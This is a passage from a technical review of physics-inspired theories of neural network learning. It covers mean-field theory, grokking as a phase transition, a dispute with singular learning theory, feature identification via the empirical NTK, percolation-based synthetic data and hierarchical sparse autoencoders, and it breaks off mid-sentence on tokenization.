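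Some datasets have structure that does not appear in low-order correlations. Suppose three pixels are independently $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and a fourth is their product. Every mean, pair correlation and triple correlation is zero, as it would be for four independent pixels, and only the four-point function differs. For any chosen order, a similar rule on more pixels leaves all correlations up to that order unchanged.

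Vaintrob noted in the discussion of *Renormalization Redux* that even a Gaussian model can learn MNIST, so the dataset doesn't seem to contain much structure of this kind. A method that adds third-order correlations should therefore do well on it, whether or not the method would work on harder data. The MNIST result shows that the NCoder works as designed, but it is little evidence that a short list of correlation functions could describe a language model's training text or its activations.

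## Mean-field theory for networks that learn features

The expansion in $1/N$ and the cutoffs on kernel modes both start from a kernel fixed before training. Vaintrob and Greenspan (2026) point out in *Mean field sequence* that corrections to such a theory help only where the fixed kernel already performs well. On modular addition, for example, the known fixed-kernel methods only memorise their training data. Mean-field theory lets the kernel change. It treats each neuron as a random draw from a distribution that depends on the average output of all the others, and requires neurons drawn from that distribution to produce the same average.

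### The self-consistency equations

Infinite width alone does not freeze a kernel. The result depends on how the output weights shrink as the network gets wider. Consider the network

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^N a_i\,\varphi(w_i\cdot x),$$

where $\varphi$ is a fixed nonlinear function. In the standard scaling, the untrained $a_i$ have a typical size of $1/\sqrt N$. Their random contributions add up to an output of order 1, and small coordinated changes are enough to fit the data. In the mean-field scaling, the $a_i$ have a typical size of $1/N$, and the random contributions add up to only about $1/\sqrt N$. The network can produce an output of order 1 only if many neurons contribute with the same sign, so the hidden weights have to change.

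Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, use this theory for networks trained on $n$ examples $x_\mu$ with answers $y_\mu$. Training is gradient descent with weight decay and added noise, continued until the weights reach equilibrium. Without data, each output weight would have variance $\sigma_a^2/N$ and each hidden weight variance $\sigma_w^2$. The noise enters the equations as a variance $\sigma^2$ in the answers. One solves them as follows:

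1. Guess the average output $\bar f$ and compute the remaining error, $t_\mu = (y_\mu-\bar f(x_\mu))/\sigma^2$.
2. Draw each neuron's hidden weights $w$ independently from the density $e^{-S(w)}/Z$, with
$$S(w) = \frac{|w|^2}{2\sigma_w^2} - \frac{\sigma_a^2}{2N}\Big(\sum_\mu t_\mu\,\varphi(w\cdot x_\mu)\Big)^2 .$$
3. Average over this distribution to obtain the kernel, $Q_{\mu\nu} = \sigma_a^2\,\langle\varphi(w\cdot x_\mu)\,\varphi(w\cdot x_\nu)\rangle$.
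4. Compute the average output that this kernel produces, $\bar f = Q\,(Q+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}y$, and adjust the guess until the two agree.

The second term of $S$ makes a neuron's hidden weights more probable if its output correlates with the remaining error. Neurons affect each other only through $\bar f$, so they are independent once $\bar f$ is known. The equations become exact as $N\to\infty$ and $\sigma_a^2\to0$.

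Ringel and colleagues warn that solving the equations of such a theory can take more computation than training the network. Here $Q$ has $n^2$ entries and $w$ has as many components as the input. The method is practical only for tasks where a few numbers can replace $Q$ and $w$.

### When the series fails

A linear network, $\varphi(z)=z$, needs only two numbers. Let the inputs have independent standard normal components, and let the correct answer be the input's component along one direction, the teacher. Set $\sigma_w^2=1$ and $\sigma^2/n=\sigma_a^2$, so that the untrained kernel would learn exactly half of the target. Let $q$ be the fraction of the target that remains unlearned and $v$ the variance of the hidden weights along the teacher. For large $n$, the four steps reduce to

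$$\frac1v = 1-g\,q^2,\qquad q = \frac1{1+v},\qquad g=\frac{1}{N\sigma_a^2}.$$

The table tries several guesses for $g=10$.

| Guessed $q$ | Variance $v$ | Resulting $q$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.200 | 1.67 | 0.375 |
| 0.250 | 2.67 | 0.273 |
| 0.256 | 2.90 | 0.256 |
| 0.300 | 10.00 | 0.091 |

A larger remaining error $q$ stretches the hidden weights further along the teacher, which in turn reduces the error. Only $q=0.256$ is consistent with the stretching it causes. The network therefore learns 74 per cent of the target instead of 50, and the kernel's eigenvalue for the target grows to 2.9 times its initial value.

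Expanding the same solution in powers of $g$ gives

$$v = 1+\frac g4-\frac{g^3}{256}+\dots$$

At $g=1$ these terms give a variance of 1.246, and the exact value is 1.247. At $g=10$ the terms up to $g^2$ give 3.5, and adding the next term gives −0.4. Solving for $v$ directly avoids the series, as the self-consistent equation for the balloon diagrams did for a single variable. The standard scaling sets $\sigma_a^2=1$, so $g=1/N$ and the change in the kernel vanishes at large width. The mean-field scaling makes $\sigma_a^2$ proportional to $1/N$, which keeps $g$ the same at any width.

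### Rescaling a kernel and changing its direction

Physicists have described a trained kernel either as the initial kernel multiplied by a number or as the initial kernel stretched along particular directions. *From Kernels to Features* (Rubin, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) calls these descriptions rescaling and adaptation, and compares them.

Rescaling the kernel by a factor $c$ has the same effect on the average prediction as dividing the noise $\sigma^2$ by $c$. The threshold for learning a mode moves from $\sigma^2/n$ to $\sigma^2/(cn)$, but the order of the modes stays the same. Adaptation, by contrast, can move a useful mode ahead of others that started with larger eigenvalues.

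In the linear example, training changes the kernel from $\sigma_a^2\,x\cdot x'$ to

$$\sigma_a^2\big[x\cdot x' + 1.9\,(w_*\!\cdot x)(w_*\!\cdot x')\big],$$

where $w_*$ is the teacher's direction. This is adaptation, but multiplying the whole kernel by 2.9 would give the same average prediction. Rubin, Fischer and colleagues show that the two descriptions always agree in this way on the average output of a linear network. To see which one is correct, an analyst has to look at the hidden weights. Greenspan and colleagues relate the distinction to their own agenda, with rescaling as a change in the scale of a description and adaptation as a change in its content.

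*A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) cites theories that rescale the kernel of a fully connected network, by a single factor or by one per layer. These theories match the measured error on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, though researchers don't believe that fully connected networks learn strong representations of these data. Rescaling isn't enough for convolutional networks, which need a kernel that changes differently at different places in the image.

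*Critical feature learning in deep neural networks* (2024) correctly predicts how the kernel of a deep nonlinear network adapts to the target, which earlier rescaling theories could not do. In a network with three layers of kernels, changing only the scale of the output layer strengthened adaptation in all three. Adaptation was strongest slightly away from the critical setting of the initial weights.

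### Grokking as a phase transition

Grokking is a sudden rise in test accuracy after a long period of poor performance. Researchers usually observe it over training time, but it also occurs as the number of examples grows. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel study networks at equilibrium, so they look for the rise as they vary the noise, the amount of data or the width.

Their explanation compares grokking to condensation. Suppose one number $\Phi$ describes a neuron and its action is $d\,\hat S(\Phi)$ with $d$ large. Nearly all neurons then lie close to the lowest minimum of $\hat S$. If a second minimum becomes equally deep, neurons can occupy either, and the average of $\Phi$ can change abruptly, which physicists call a first-order transition. When vapour is compressed, each droplet that forms lowers the pressure that caused it to form, so vapour and liquid coexist over a range of volumes. Similarly,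 each neuron that specialises reduces the error that drives specialisation, so for a range of settings only some neurons specialise.

The first task has a cubic teacher,

$$y = z+\epsilon\,(z^3-3z),\qquad z=w_*\!\cdot x,\qquad \epsilon=-0.3,$$

where the two terms are uncorrelated, and the network uses the error function as $\varphi$. A neuron's overlap with the teacher, $\Phi=w\cdot w_*$, is the only number that matters. Up to the transition, its action is

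$$S(\Phi) = d\left[\frac{\Phi^2}{2\sigma_w^2}-\frac{2u}{\pi}\,\frac{\Phi^2}{D}\left(b-\frac{2c\,\Phi^2}{D}\right)^2\right],$$

with $D=1+2\sigma_w^2+2\Phi^2$, and with $b$ and $c$ for the coefficients of the linear and cubic parts of the remaining error. Here $d$ is the number of input components, and the hidden weights of an untrained neuron have a total variance of $\sigma_w^2$. The settings enter through the effective interaction

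$$u=\frac{n^2\sigma_a^2}{\sigma^4 dN}.$$

A neuron weakly aligned with the teacher responds almost linearly and helps fit only the teacher's linear part. A more strongly aligned neuron responds nonlinearly and also helps fit the cubic part, because $c$ is negative and makes the bracket grow with $\Phi$. This creates minima near $\Phi=\pm1$, which become as deep as the minimum at zero when $u\approx30.2$.

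Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel trained 200 networks with different random starts and data. The smallest had 700 neurons, 150 input components and 3,000 examples, with $\sigma_w^2=0.5$ and $\sigma_a^2=8/N$. For these values, $u=30.2$ corresponds to $\sigma^2=0.18$. As they scaled up the networks, a sharp transition developed near this noise level, where the networks began to learn the cubic part. The distribution of $\Phi$ across neurons also approached the predicted curve on both sides of the transition. The remaining deviations were largest close to it, as expected in finite networks. At $d=150$ the predicted barrier between the valleys is low, with neurons at its top only about five times rarer than neurons in a valley.

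A fixed kernel treats all cubic functions of the input alike. There are about half a million of them at $d=150$, so it would need roughly that many examples to learn the teacher's cubic part. The trained networks began to learn it from 3,000 examples, because neurons had aligned with the teacher to fit its linear part, and the same alignment helped them fit the cubic part. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel say more work is needed to prove that this changes how the required amount of data grows with $d$.

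The second task is addition modulo a prime $P$. The input marks two numbers and the network has to identify their sum, using $\varphi(z)=z^2$. Because of the symmetry of the task, the Fourier modes of the hidden weights separate, and a single number $A$, between 0 and 1, measures the error that remains. For one frequency with equal power $\Phi$ in the weights for both numbers, the action is proportional to

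$$P\left[\Phi-u A^2\Phi^2+\frac{\gamma}{3}\Phi^3\right],$$

where $u=2\sigma_a^2P^2/(N\sigma^4)$ and $\gamma$ is the strength of an additional weight penalty. Lowering the noise increases $u$ and deepens a valley away from zero. Once neurons occupy it, $A$ starts to fall, which holds the valley at almost the same depth while the noise continues to drop. The table gives the three phases for $N=1{,}000$ and $P=401$.

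| Phase | Where the neurons are | Noise $\sigma^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian feature learning | all around zero, with the spread adapted to the target | above 0.227 |
| first mixture phase | some around zero, others in the new valleys | 0.227 to 0.175 |
| second mixture phase | almost all in the new valleys | below 0.175 |

The remaining error $A$ goes from 1 to 0.7 across the first mixture phase, which Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel interpret as grokking.

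Vaintrob and Greenspan say this result completely explains the modular-addition network, has been experimentally verified to extremely high precision, and predicts the fraction of the data at which grokking occurs. The main text of Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel's paper supports less than that. The 200 networks they trained learned the cubic task, and the phases for modular addition come from solving the theory numerically. For modular addition, the only comparison with trained networks is to earlier experiments by Andrey Gromov, whose networks had the cosine-shaped weights that the theory predicts. The modular-addition calculation uses all $P^2$ pairs of numbers and varies the noise, so it has no held-out examples for measuring generalisation. For both tasks, the theory also approximates sums over examples with integrals, which removes the gap between training and test error. Rubin, Seroussi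 and Ringel chose the additional weight penalty to keep the frequencies separate, but found similar behaviour with a more natural one.

### Neurons trained alone

Vaintrob and Greenspan tested self-consistency directly. They trained a wide network with one hidden layer on a function of two input variables, with unlimited data and a bounded activation function. Each neuron has two hidden weights, so it can be plotted as a point in the plane. After training, the points formed a cloverleaf instead of the round cloud a Gaussian theory would predict.

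Vaintrob and Greenspan then trained 2,048 single neurons independently from random starts, each to fit what the full network had left unexplained. Plotted together, the neurons formed the same cloverleaf, and combining them into a new network gave a very similar loss. As a control, they replaced the trained network with one closer to the Gaussian regime and repeated the procedure, and the separately trained neurons did not match that network.

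A commenter on *Mean field sequence* found the method hard to follow and asked whether each small model had a single hidden neuron and whether combining the models meant adding their outputs. If so, the commenter was surprised that neurons trained on the difference between the correct answer and the network's output could add up to that output again. No one had answered these questions as of July 2026.

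The linear example shows how this can happen. The full network leaves 25.6 per cent of the target unlearned, and every neuron responds to this error. A new neuron trained on it ends up with the same distribution of weights as the neurons already in the network, and contributes on average $0.744/N$ of the target. The summed output of $N$ such neurons is therefore 74.4 per cent of the target, the same as the original output. The new neurons do not correct the error because each responds to it independently of the others.

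Vaintrob and Greenspan report the match with plots and the phrase "very similar loss", but give no numerical values. They promised a second instalment with the physics, experimental details and code. In a later post, *Generalization and infinite width*, Vaintrob still hoped to explain the mathematics in future posts with Greenspan.

Another reader asked whether the method needs a large surplus of neurons, and what happens when a small network relies on superposition. Vaintrob replied that it needs fewer neurons than one might think. The distribution of neurons may have many dimensions, but the output on a given input is a single average, whose error falls roughly as $\ln N/\sqrt N$. This assumes that a suitable distribution exists, which he said was the hard part to prove.

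For superposition, he pointed to a model in which each superposed component has its own mean-field theory. The components interact through an additional quadratic term in the action, which represents interference. At small width, this term changes the theory considerably, and the usual mean-field setting no longer applies.

*Generalization and infinite width* extends the idea to a large network that runs many circuits in parallel. The circuits share a limited total weight, so each one is under more pressure to keep its weights small than it would be alone. Under the standard scaling, each circuit could then behave as if it were in the mean-field regime. Vaintrob calls this general picture a cartoon, but says he can work it out fully for one model, a network that removes noise from sparse signals.

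### The dispute with singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, or SLT, also describes networks in equilibrium. It goes back to Sumio Watanabe and concerns the limit in which the number of examples $n$ grows while the network stays the same. The free energy, $-\ln Z$, then grows as

$$F \approx nL_0+\lambda\ln n ,$$

where $L_0$ is the lowest achievable loss per example. The learning coefficient $\lambda$ depends on the shape of the loss near its minimum. In an ordinary statistical model it is half the number of parameters, and in a singular one, where the minimum is flatter, it is smaller.

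In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Vaintrob accepts the theorem but doubts that it describes real networks at realistic amounts of data. He takes modular addition as his main example. According to the mean-field solution, each neuron draws its weights from a broad distribution, so to leading order the free energy is a sum of equal contributions from the neurons. No single minimum dominates it. SLT requires $\lambda$ to be a rational number, whereas the mean-field value is an integral over the neuron distribution and in general is not rational. In the linear example, the relative entropy between trained and untrained hidden weights is

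$$\tfrac12\,(v-1-\ln v)\approx0.42$$

per neuron, and it varies continuously with $g$.

Vaintrob also objects that the theorem requires an exact singularity. A loss of $\theta^4$ has $\lambda=1/4$. If the true loss is $\theta^4+0.01\,\theta^2$, the theorem gives $\lambda=1/2$, but the network behaves as if $\lambda$ were $1/4$ until $n$ reaches about 10,000. The approximate singularity therefore describes learning at moderate $n$, where the theorem does not guarantee anything. In the worst case, the amount of data needed to reach the limit grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Vaintrob admits that such worst cases often do not occur in practice, so he relies on examples.

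His other example factorises a weight matrix into two narrower ones. The singular values of real weight matrices fall roughly as a power law, with no gap between large and negligible ones. He finds that treating the small values as zero, as an SLT description would, gives the wrong power law for the free energy.

No defender of SLT appears to have answered the modular-addition argument. Proponents had earlier said that whether the large-data limit is valid is an empirical question, and that SLT's formula worked surprisingly well for small $n$ in toy models. Measurements could settle this for modular addition. *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, a hackathon project by Nina Panickssery and Vaintrob, had already estimated $\lambda$ for trained networks by adding noise to their weights. Vaintrob says that such estimates distinguish networks that memorise from networks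 that generalise, and he regards them as useful thermodynamic measurements that would be equally meaningful if SLT's formula failed. A stronger test would compare the measured free energy with both predictions as width and data vary.

### Which networks the method has reached

A theory of infinitely wide networks could describe mechanisms that narrow networks cannot implement, or miss some that they can. Vaintrob and Kaarel Hänni address this in *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026). They consider inputs of $d$ binary digits and call a target learnable if the number of examples needed grows only as a power of $d$. At a fixed depth, a target is learnable at infinite mean-field width exactly when it is learnable at some width that is a power of $d$. In the standard scaling, by contrast, infinitely wide networks can need exponentially many examples for tasks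 that take several steps.

Vaintrob explains part of the proof by cloning neurons. If a weight of 3 connects two hidden neurons, one can replace each neuron with two copies and the weight with four weights of 1.5. Each copy in the second layer still receives $1.5h+1.5h=3h$, where $h$ is the first neuron's activation, and the sum of the squared weights is still 9. Repeating this makes the network as wide as one likes without changing its output. To make a network narrower, one keeps a random subset of the neurons and accepts a small error. The full proof is much longer because the mean-field case must also account for how much random variation the weights retain.

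The theorem also answers the objection that independent neurons could not implement an algorithm together. In Vaintrob's description, each neuron draws a job at random, and the weight between two neurons depends only on their jobs. In a network that computes a logical circuit, the jobs in one layer could correspond to the circuit's gates, each of which takes input from particular jobs in the layer before. An interpretation would then list the jobs instead of the neurons.

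The bounds in the theorem get exponentially worse with depth, and Vaintrob considers them practical only for two or three layers. The published experiments are also small, covering the cubic task, the two-variable function and networks with a few hidden layers, while the MNIST and CIFAR-10 results mostly test rescaling. Vaintrob hopes the method can explain simple mechanisms in language models, such as induction heads, which continue a repeated pattern in a text, but he has not shown this. He expects it to fail where a circuit depends on one or a few neurons, because an average over many neurons does not describe those few. Interpretability researchers have found such neurons in vision models.

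## Kernel features, layered autoencoders and test data

One can compute a trained network's kernel from its gradients, without using the mean-field equations. In *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (2025), Jennifer Lin, working at PIBBSS, searches this kernel for the network's features. Other researchers in the agenda have built test data and proposed scales for language.

### Features as eigenvectors of a measured kernel

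The empirical NTK measures how similarly a network's outputs on two inputs respond to a small change in the weights. For a network with one output, evaluated on $N$ inputs, it is the $N\times N$ matrix $K=JJ^\top$, where each row of $J$ is the gradient of the output with respect to all weights at one input.

Suppose that the inputs are two French sentences and two pieces of computer code, and that the network has three weights:

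$$J=\begin{pmatrix}2&0&0.1\\2&0&-0.1\\0&1&0.1\\0&1&-0.1\end{pmatrix},\qquad K=\begin{pmatrix}4.01&3.99&0.01&-0.01\\3.99&4.01&-0.01&0.01\\0.01&-0.01&1.01&0.99\\-0.01&0.01&0.99&1.01\end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues of $K$ are 8, 2, 0.04 and 0. An eigenvector assigns a number to each input, and a feature does too, namely its strength on that input, so Lin can compare the two by the cosine of the angle between them. The first eigenvector has equal entries for the French sentences and zeros for the code, and the second has the reverse, so they match the features "French" and "code" exactly. Lin calls a large drop in the ordered eigenvalues, like the one from 2 to 0.04, a cliff. The eigenvectors with eigenvalues above the cliff are the candidate features.

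A cliff in the eigenvalues identifies a subspace but not the individual feature directions within it. If the gradients for the code also had size 2, the two leading eigenvalues would both be 8. The eigenvectors $(1,1,1,1)$ and $(1,1,-1,-1)$ would then be just as valid as "French" and "code", so an analyst would need other information to separate the features.

The reason to expect features in the kernel's leading eigenvectors comes from lazy learning, where the initial kernel determines the trained network's predictions. Some researchers conjecture that the same prediction formula, with the kernel computed after training, also approximates networks that are not lazy. Experiments support this in some cases, but nobody knows in general when it holds. Where it does hold and the kernel's eigenvalues fall steeply, the leading eigenvectors contain most of the information about the network's output.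 Lin's test networks are not lazy, and Lin describes the study as empirical work with a theoretical motivation.

A network with $C$ outputs has a kernel value for each pair of inputs and each pair of outputs. Lin either keeps a single output or stacks all the values into one matrix with $NC$ rows. A layerwise kernel uses only the gradients with respect to one layer's weights, which helps to locate a feature in the network.

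### Tests on networks with known features

Lin's first test used toy models of superposition with 50 features and either 10 or 40 hidden neurons. The first cliff fell between the features that the network could reconstruct and those it could not. The second came after the 50th eigenvalue in every case, whether or not the network stored features in overlapping directions.

The match to individual features depended on how Lin weighted the gradients. The training loss gave each feature 0.8 times the weight of the one before it. When Lin weighted the gradients in the same way, as the theory requires, the leading eigenvectors matched only the heavily weighted features. After trying several weightings, Lin found a weaker one that gave a nearly one-to-one match with all 50 features. The task is also easy for this method, because each output neuron corresponds to one feature and the stacked kernel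 already has a separate block for each output. Lin's later version of the paper does not include this test in its summary of results.

The second test used modular addition with the prime $p=29$ and a network with 512 hidden neurons, trained on 70 per cent of the 841 possible pairs. The correct features are waves in the two numbers $a$ and $b$ and in their sum, at 14 frequencies. The spectrum has two cliffs, one after the first 56 eigenvalues and one after the next 56. Each group of 56 matches the count of one sine and one cosine at each frequency for two quantities. The first 56 eigenvectors span the waves in $a$ and $b$, and the next 56 align with waves in the sum and the difference.

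Lin measures the match by adding up the squared cosines between the eigenvectors and a family of waves. A perfect score equals the number of waves in the family. For this network, the later version reports 27.54 and 26.53 out of 28. A random 56-dimensional subspace of functions on the 841 pairs would score about 1.9.

However, the first cliff exists before training. The first layer's kernel contains the factor $x\cdot x'$, which equals the number of addends that two inputs share. It is 1 for the sums 3+5 and 3+9, and 0 for 3+5 and 4+9. Adding the same amount to every first number leaves this factor unchanged, and this symmetry makes waves in $a$ and $b$ approximate eigenvectors of the kernel even in an untrained network. Half of the match therefore reflects how the task is encoded rather than anything the network has learned. Lin suggests that one could perhaps have predicted from this symmetry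 that the network would use waves.

The individual eigenvectors above the first cliff were mixtures of waves. Lin separated the waves by rotating the eigenvectors towards functions that vary smoothly along $a$ or $b$. This requires knowing that the inputs form a grid, and nobody knows of a comparable grid for text.

The second cliff is evidence of learning. It appeared around the 90th pass through the training data, when the test accuracy jumped. The overlap with waves in the sum grew smoothly throughout training, and fastest near the start of the jump. The mean-field account of grokking derives a transition from equations, whereas this signal comes from repeated measurements during training. The overlap can serve as a monitor only if one knows beforehand which features to look for.

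Lin also tested a one-layer transformer, which used only two frequencies and therefore has families of four waves. The overlaps were between 3.86 and 3.97 out of 4. In Lin's formulas, the kernels of two of the weight matrices barely depend on the gradients. The kernel of the last matrix, which converts the network's internal state into outputs, contains only the inner products of those states. Its eigenvectors are therefore the principal components of the activations, computed without subtracting the mean. The same is true of the second matrix in the block before it, up to a fixed factor for the outputs. These tests show that the activations contain the waves, but principal component analysis would have found them too.

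### A test on a small language model

A language model's kernel is too large to store. Lin used Gemma-3-270M, a small model from Google with a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens. With 1,024 inputs, the stacked matrix would have 268 million rows, and Lin estimates that the gradients alone would take 40,000 gigabytes. The Lanczos method finds the leading eigenvectors by repeatedly multiplying vectors by the matrix, without storing the matrix itself. Lin also replaced the vocabulary with the 640 components of the model's internal state, which reduces the matrix to 655,360 rows.

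The inputs were passages from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and the features were grammatical properties of the next word. At each of the model's 18 layers, Lin computed 25 eigenvectors from one weight matrix and 25 principal components of the activations. Lin used half of the data to choose the best direction of each kind for each feature, and the other half to score that direction. The score is the probability that an example with the feature ranks above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

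| Property of the next word | Best kernel eigenvector | Best principal component |
|---|---|---|
| infinitive | 0.9995 | 0.983 |
| noun | 0.994 | 0.964 |
| verb | 0.968 | 0.934 |
| adverb | 0.838 | 0.789 |
| plural | 0.799 | 0.718 |
| determiner | 0.758 | 0.717 |
| third person | 0.841 | 0.859 |

The kernel did better by about 0.03 on average, and it did better on 13 of the 14 properties, including all eight parts of speech. In the 20 passages that scored highest on the "infinitive" eigenvector, the next word was always a verb, after phrases such as "started to" or "didn't".

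This is a modest advantage over a simple method. The grammatical class of the next word is closely related to the model's output, and a kernel built from output gradients should be good at finding such properties. The test provides less evidence about features that affect the output only indirectly. The two methods also used different activations. The kernel depends on the neurons inside a layer, while Lin took the principal components after the layer had added its result to the model's running state. Lin didn't compare the kernel method with an SAE because the 65,000 tokens of text were too few to train one, but sees the method's ability to work with so little data as an advantage. Nobody has yet intervened on these directions to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

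Field theory helped produce this method. The kernel comes from the theory of very wide networks, and Lin describes keeping only the leading eigenvectors as a naive application of renormalization, with a hard cutoff on the spectrum. But researchers studying adversarial training had already plotted kernel eigenvectors of small image networks as candidate features in 2022. The method also has no couplings or corrections and doesn't estimate how much the discarded eigenvectors matter.

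### Data with clusters inside clusters

For Gemma, Lin had to take the correct features from an automatic grammar tagger, which may not reflect how the model divides up language. Synthetic data avoid this problem if their structure is known and resembles that of real data. In *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, Brill (2024) derives such a structure from percolation theory, a branch of statistical physics. The theory describes a grid whose sites are each filled at random with probability $p$. Neighbouring filled sites form clusters. All clusters are finite when $p$ is below a threshold $p_c$, and one cluster spans the whole grid when $p$ is above it.

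In Brill's model, each site is a possible input, and a cluster contains inputs that the same function can handle. For example, writing sonnets and writing Python code might belong to different clusters. Brill treats the pattern as random because a general-purpose learner's input format has no particular relation to the structure of its tasks.

At the threshold in six or more dimensions, the number of clusters of size $s$ falls as $s^{-5/2}$. The chance that a filled site belongs to a cluster of size $s$ or larger is proportional to $s^{-1/2}$, so the $k$th largest cluster has a size proportional to $k^{-2}$. A model that has learned the $k$ largest clusters has a remaining error proportional to $1/k$. The model must also approximate the function on each cluster. A cluster is a fractal of dimension $D=4$, so with $m$ parameters the error on it falls as $m^{-c/4}$, where $c$ is at least 2 for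 approximation by step functions and at least 4 for a ReLU network.

| Error as a function of | Limited by the number of clusters learned | Limited by approximation within clusters |
|---|---|---|
| model size $N$ | $N^{-1}$ | $N^{-c/4}$ |
| number of examples $n$ | $n^{-1/2}$ | $n^{-c/4}$ |

The smaller exponent dominates. With $c=4$, the model-size law lies on the boundary between the two cases, and the error falls as $n^{-1/2}$ with more data. Above the threshold, a single cluster dominates and the exponent is $c/D$, where $D$ grows from 4 towards the dimension of the grid.

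In the solvable model of scaling laws and in the renormalization calculations, theorists choose the exponent of the data's spectrum. In Brill's model, percolation theory fixes this exponent, which makes the model easier to refute. But measured exponents for real networks are often about 0.1, much smaller than those in the table. Above the threshold, $c=4$ would give 0.1 only if $D=40$. Brill counts effective degrees of freedom instead of parameters and does not settle how to convert between them, so exponents measured against parameter count do not yet test the theory. Brill's tests used nearest-neighbour regression on simulated clusters.

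Brill and Carlson (2026), in *Critical Percolation as a Synthetic Data Model for Interpretability*, turn the model into a data generator with a recorded hierarchy. At first, every point is a cluster of its own with one hidden variable, or latent. Clusters then merge in pairs, and each merger adds a latent that all points in the merged cluster share. If $k$ clusters with $n$ points in total remain, clusters of sizes $n_i$ and $n_j$ merge next with probability

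$$\frac{n_i+n_j}{n(k-1)}.$$

For clusters of 5, 3 and 2 points, the probability of merging is 0.40 for the 5 and the 3, 0.35 for the 5 and the 2, and 0.25 for the 3 and the 2. Running the process backwards splits a cluster into smaller ones with the same statistics, so the data contain clusters within clusters at every scale. The network receives each point's position and has to predict a target, which is the sum of the point's latents divided by the square root of the number of latents. The latents are standard normal numbers.

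For example, let points 1 and 2 merge first and point 3 join them afterwards. If their own latents are 0.3, −0.1 and 0.8, and the two mergers add −0.5 and 1.2, the targets are

$$\frac{1.2-0.5+0.3}{\sqrt3}=0.58,\qquad \frac{1.2-0.5-0.1}{\sqrt3}=0.35,\qquad \frac{1.2+0.8}{\sqrt2}=1.41 .$$

In a cluster of 200,000 points, each point has about 560 latents on average. Ignoring a latent shared by 2,000 of the points, or 1 per cent, adds an error of only a few parts in 100,000 of the target's variance. The data are useful for testing a coarse-graining scheme because an analyst can compute the error from removing all latents below a chosen size and compare it with the scheme's estimate.

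So far, Brill and Carlson have tested only whether networks represent the latents. They trained networks with three blocks on one cluster of 200,000 points and on a mixture that began with two million points. The networks explained 94 per cent of the variance in the targets for the cluster and 88 per cent for the mixture, compared with 51 and 39 per cent for linear regression. Linear probes, which predict a latent as a weighted sum of their inputs, did better on the networks' activations than on the raw data. The advantage was smallest for latents shared by many points, perhaps because the raw data already reveal the coarse structure.

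The probes did about equally well on all three blocks, with no sign that the network builds the hierarchy layer by layer. This is evidence against the idea that each layer coarse-grains the one before, though only for a shallow network on one kind of task.

The hierarchy is also only one of the two kinds found in real data. It sorts examples into classes and subclasses, such as spaniels within dogs and dogs within animals, but it doesn't combine parts into wholes, as words form a sentence. The generator produces vectors with numerical targets, not text. Brill and Carlson leave it to later work to test whether SAEs trained on these networks split features as they do on language models.

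This tool draws on statistical physics more than any other in the agenda, because percolation theory determines the cluster sizes and the fractal dimension without tuning. However, the theory does not describe what a network does with the data.

### Autoencoders that order their features

Enlarging an SAE's dictionary can damage general features as well as add finer ones. Suppose a layer represents "animal" and "dog" by perpendicular directions of length 1, and both are active for a dog. A dictionary with these two directions needs a total strength of 2 to represent the dog. If the second direction is instead "animal plus dog", scaled to length 1, one feature with strength 1.41 is enough. The penalty on strengths therefore favours an "animal" feature that is inactive for dogs, an effect interpretability researchers call feature absorption.

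Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, counter it by training nested dictionaries together, like Russian dolls. They choose sizes $m_1<m_2<\dots$ and require the first $m_i$ features to reconstruct the activation $a$ on their own, for every $i$. The reconstruction part of the loss is then

$$\sum_i\Big|\,a-\sum_{j\le m_i}z_j d_j\Big|^2 .$$

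If the smallest dictionary contains only the "animal" feature, leaving that feature inactive for a dog gives a squared error of 2, while activating it gives 1. Training therefore pushes the first features to be general and later ones to specialise. Bussmann and colleagues either fix the dictionary sizes in advance or draw them at random for each batch.

Matching pursuit changes the encoder instead, picking directions one at a time. An ordinary SAE computes all strengths at once, so it can pick redundant directions when some are similar. Take the directions $(1,0)$, $(0.8,0.6)$ and $(0,1)$, and the activation $(2,0.5)$. Their inner products with the activation are 2, 1.9 and 0.5, so an encoder that keeps the two largest picks the first two directions, which are nearly redundant. Matching pursuit picks $(1,0)$ with strength 2, subtracts it and compares the directions with the remainder $(0,0.5)$.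 It then picks $(0,1)$ with strength 0.5, and the reconstruction is exact. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues that natural concepts often have such similar directions, which limits encoders that compute all strengths at once. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) tested matching pursuit on synthetic data with a known hierarchy. The method picks general features before specific ones when the general features are the strongest.

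A third design builds the levels into the architecture. In *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025), a small SAE finds general concepts, and each active concept can switch on a specialised SAE that finds its variants. The idea came from earlier measurements of how language models arrange categories in activation space.

None of these designs came from field theory. The nested dictionaries adapt a method for shortening embedding vectors, and matching pursuit comes from sparse coding. Greenspan and colleagues cite Matryoshka SAEs as a partial answer to the problem of scale, and a dictionary size $m_i$ resembles a cutoff. But researchers set it by hand or draw it at random instead of deriving it from the network, and the design limits only the average reconstruction error. Brill and Carlson nevertheless credit the Matryoshka and matching-pursuit designs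 with excellent reconstruction and with interpretable features at several levels of abstraction.

The agenda's own SAE design is a probabilistic one by Andrew Mack and colleagues, which the February 2026 position paper lists as forthcoming. No preprint seems to have appeared by October 2026, so there are no results to compare with existing designs.

### Tokenization as a scale

Language models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The usual way to choose them, byte-pair encoding, starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair into a new token. In "banana", for example, merging "a" and "n" gives "b", "an", "an", "a". In *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers*, Berman and Stapleton (2026) propose using the number of merges as a scale of language, from letters at the fine end to words and phrases at the coarse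 end.

They ask how entropy, the average unpredictability of a token, changes along this scale. By Zipf's law, the $s$th most common word in a language has a frequency roughly proportional to $1/s$. For a vocabulary of $V$ tokens that follows the law exactly, their formula for the entropy becomes

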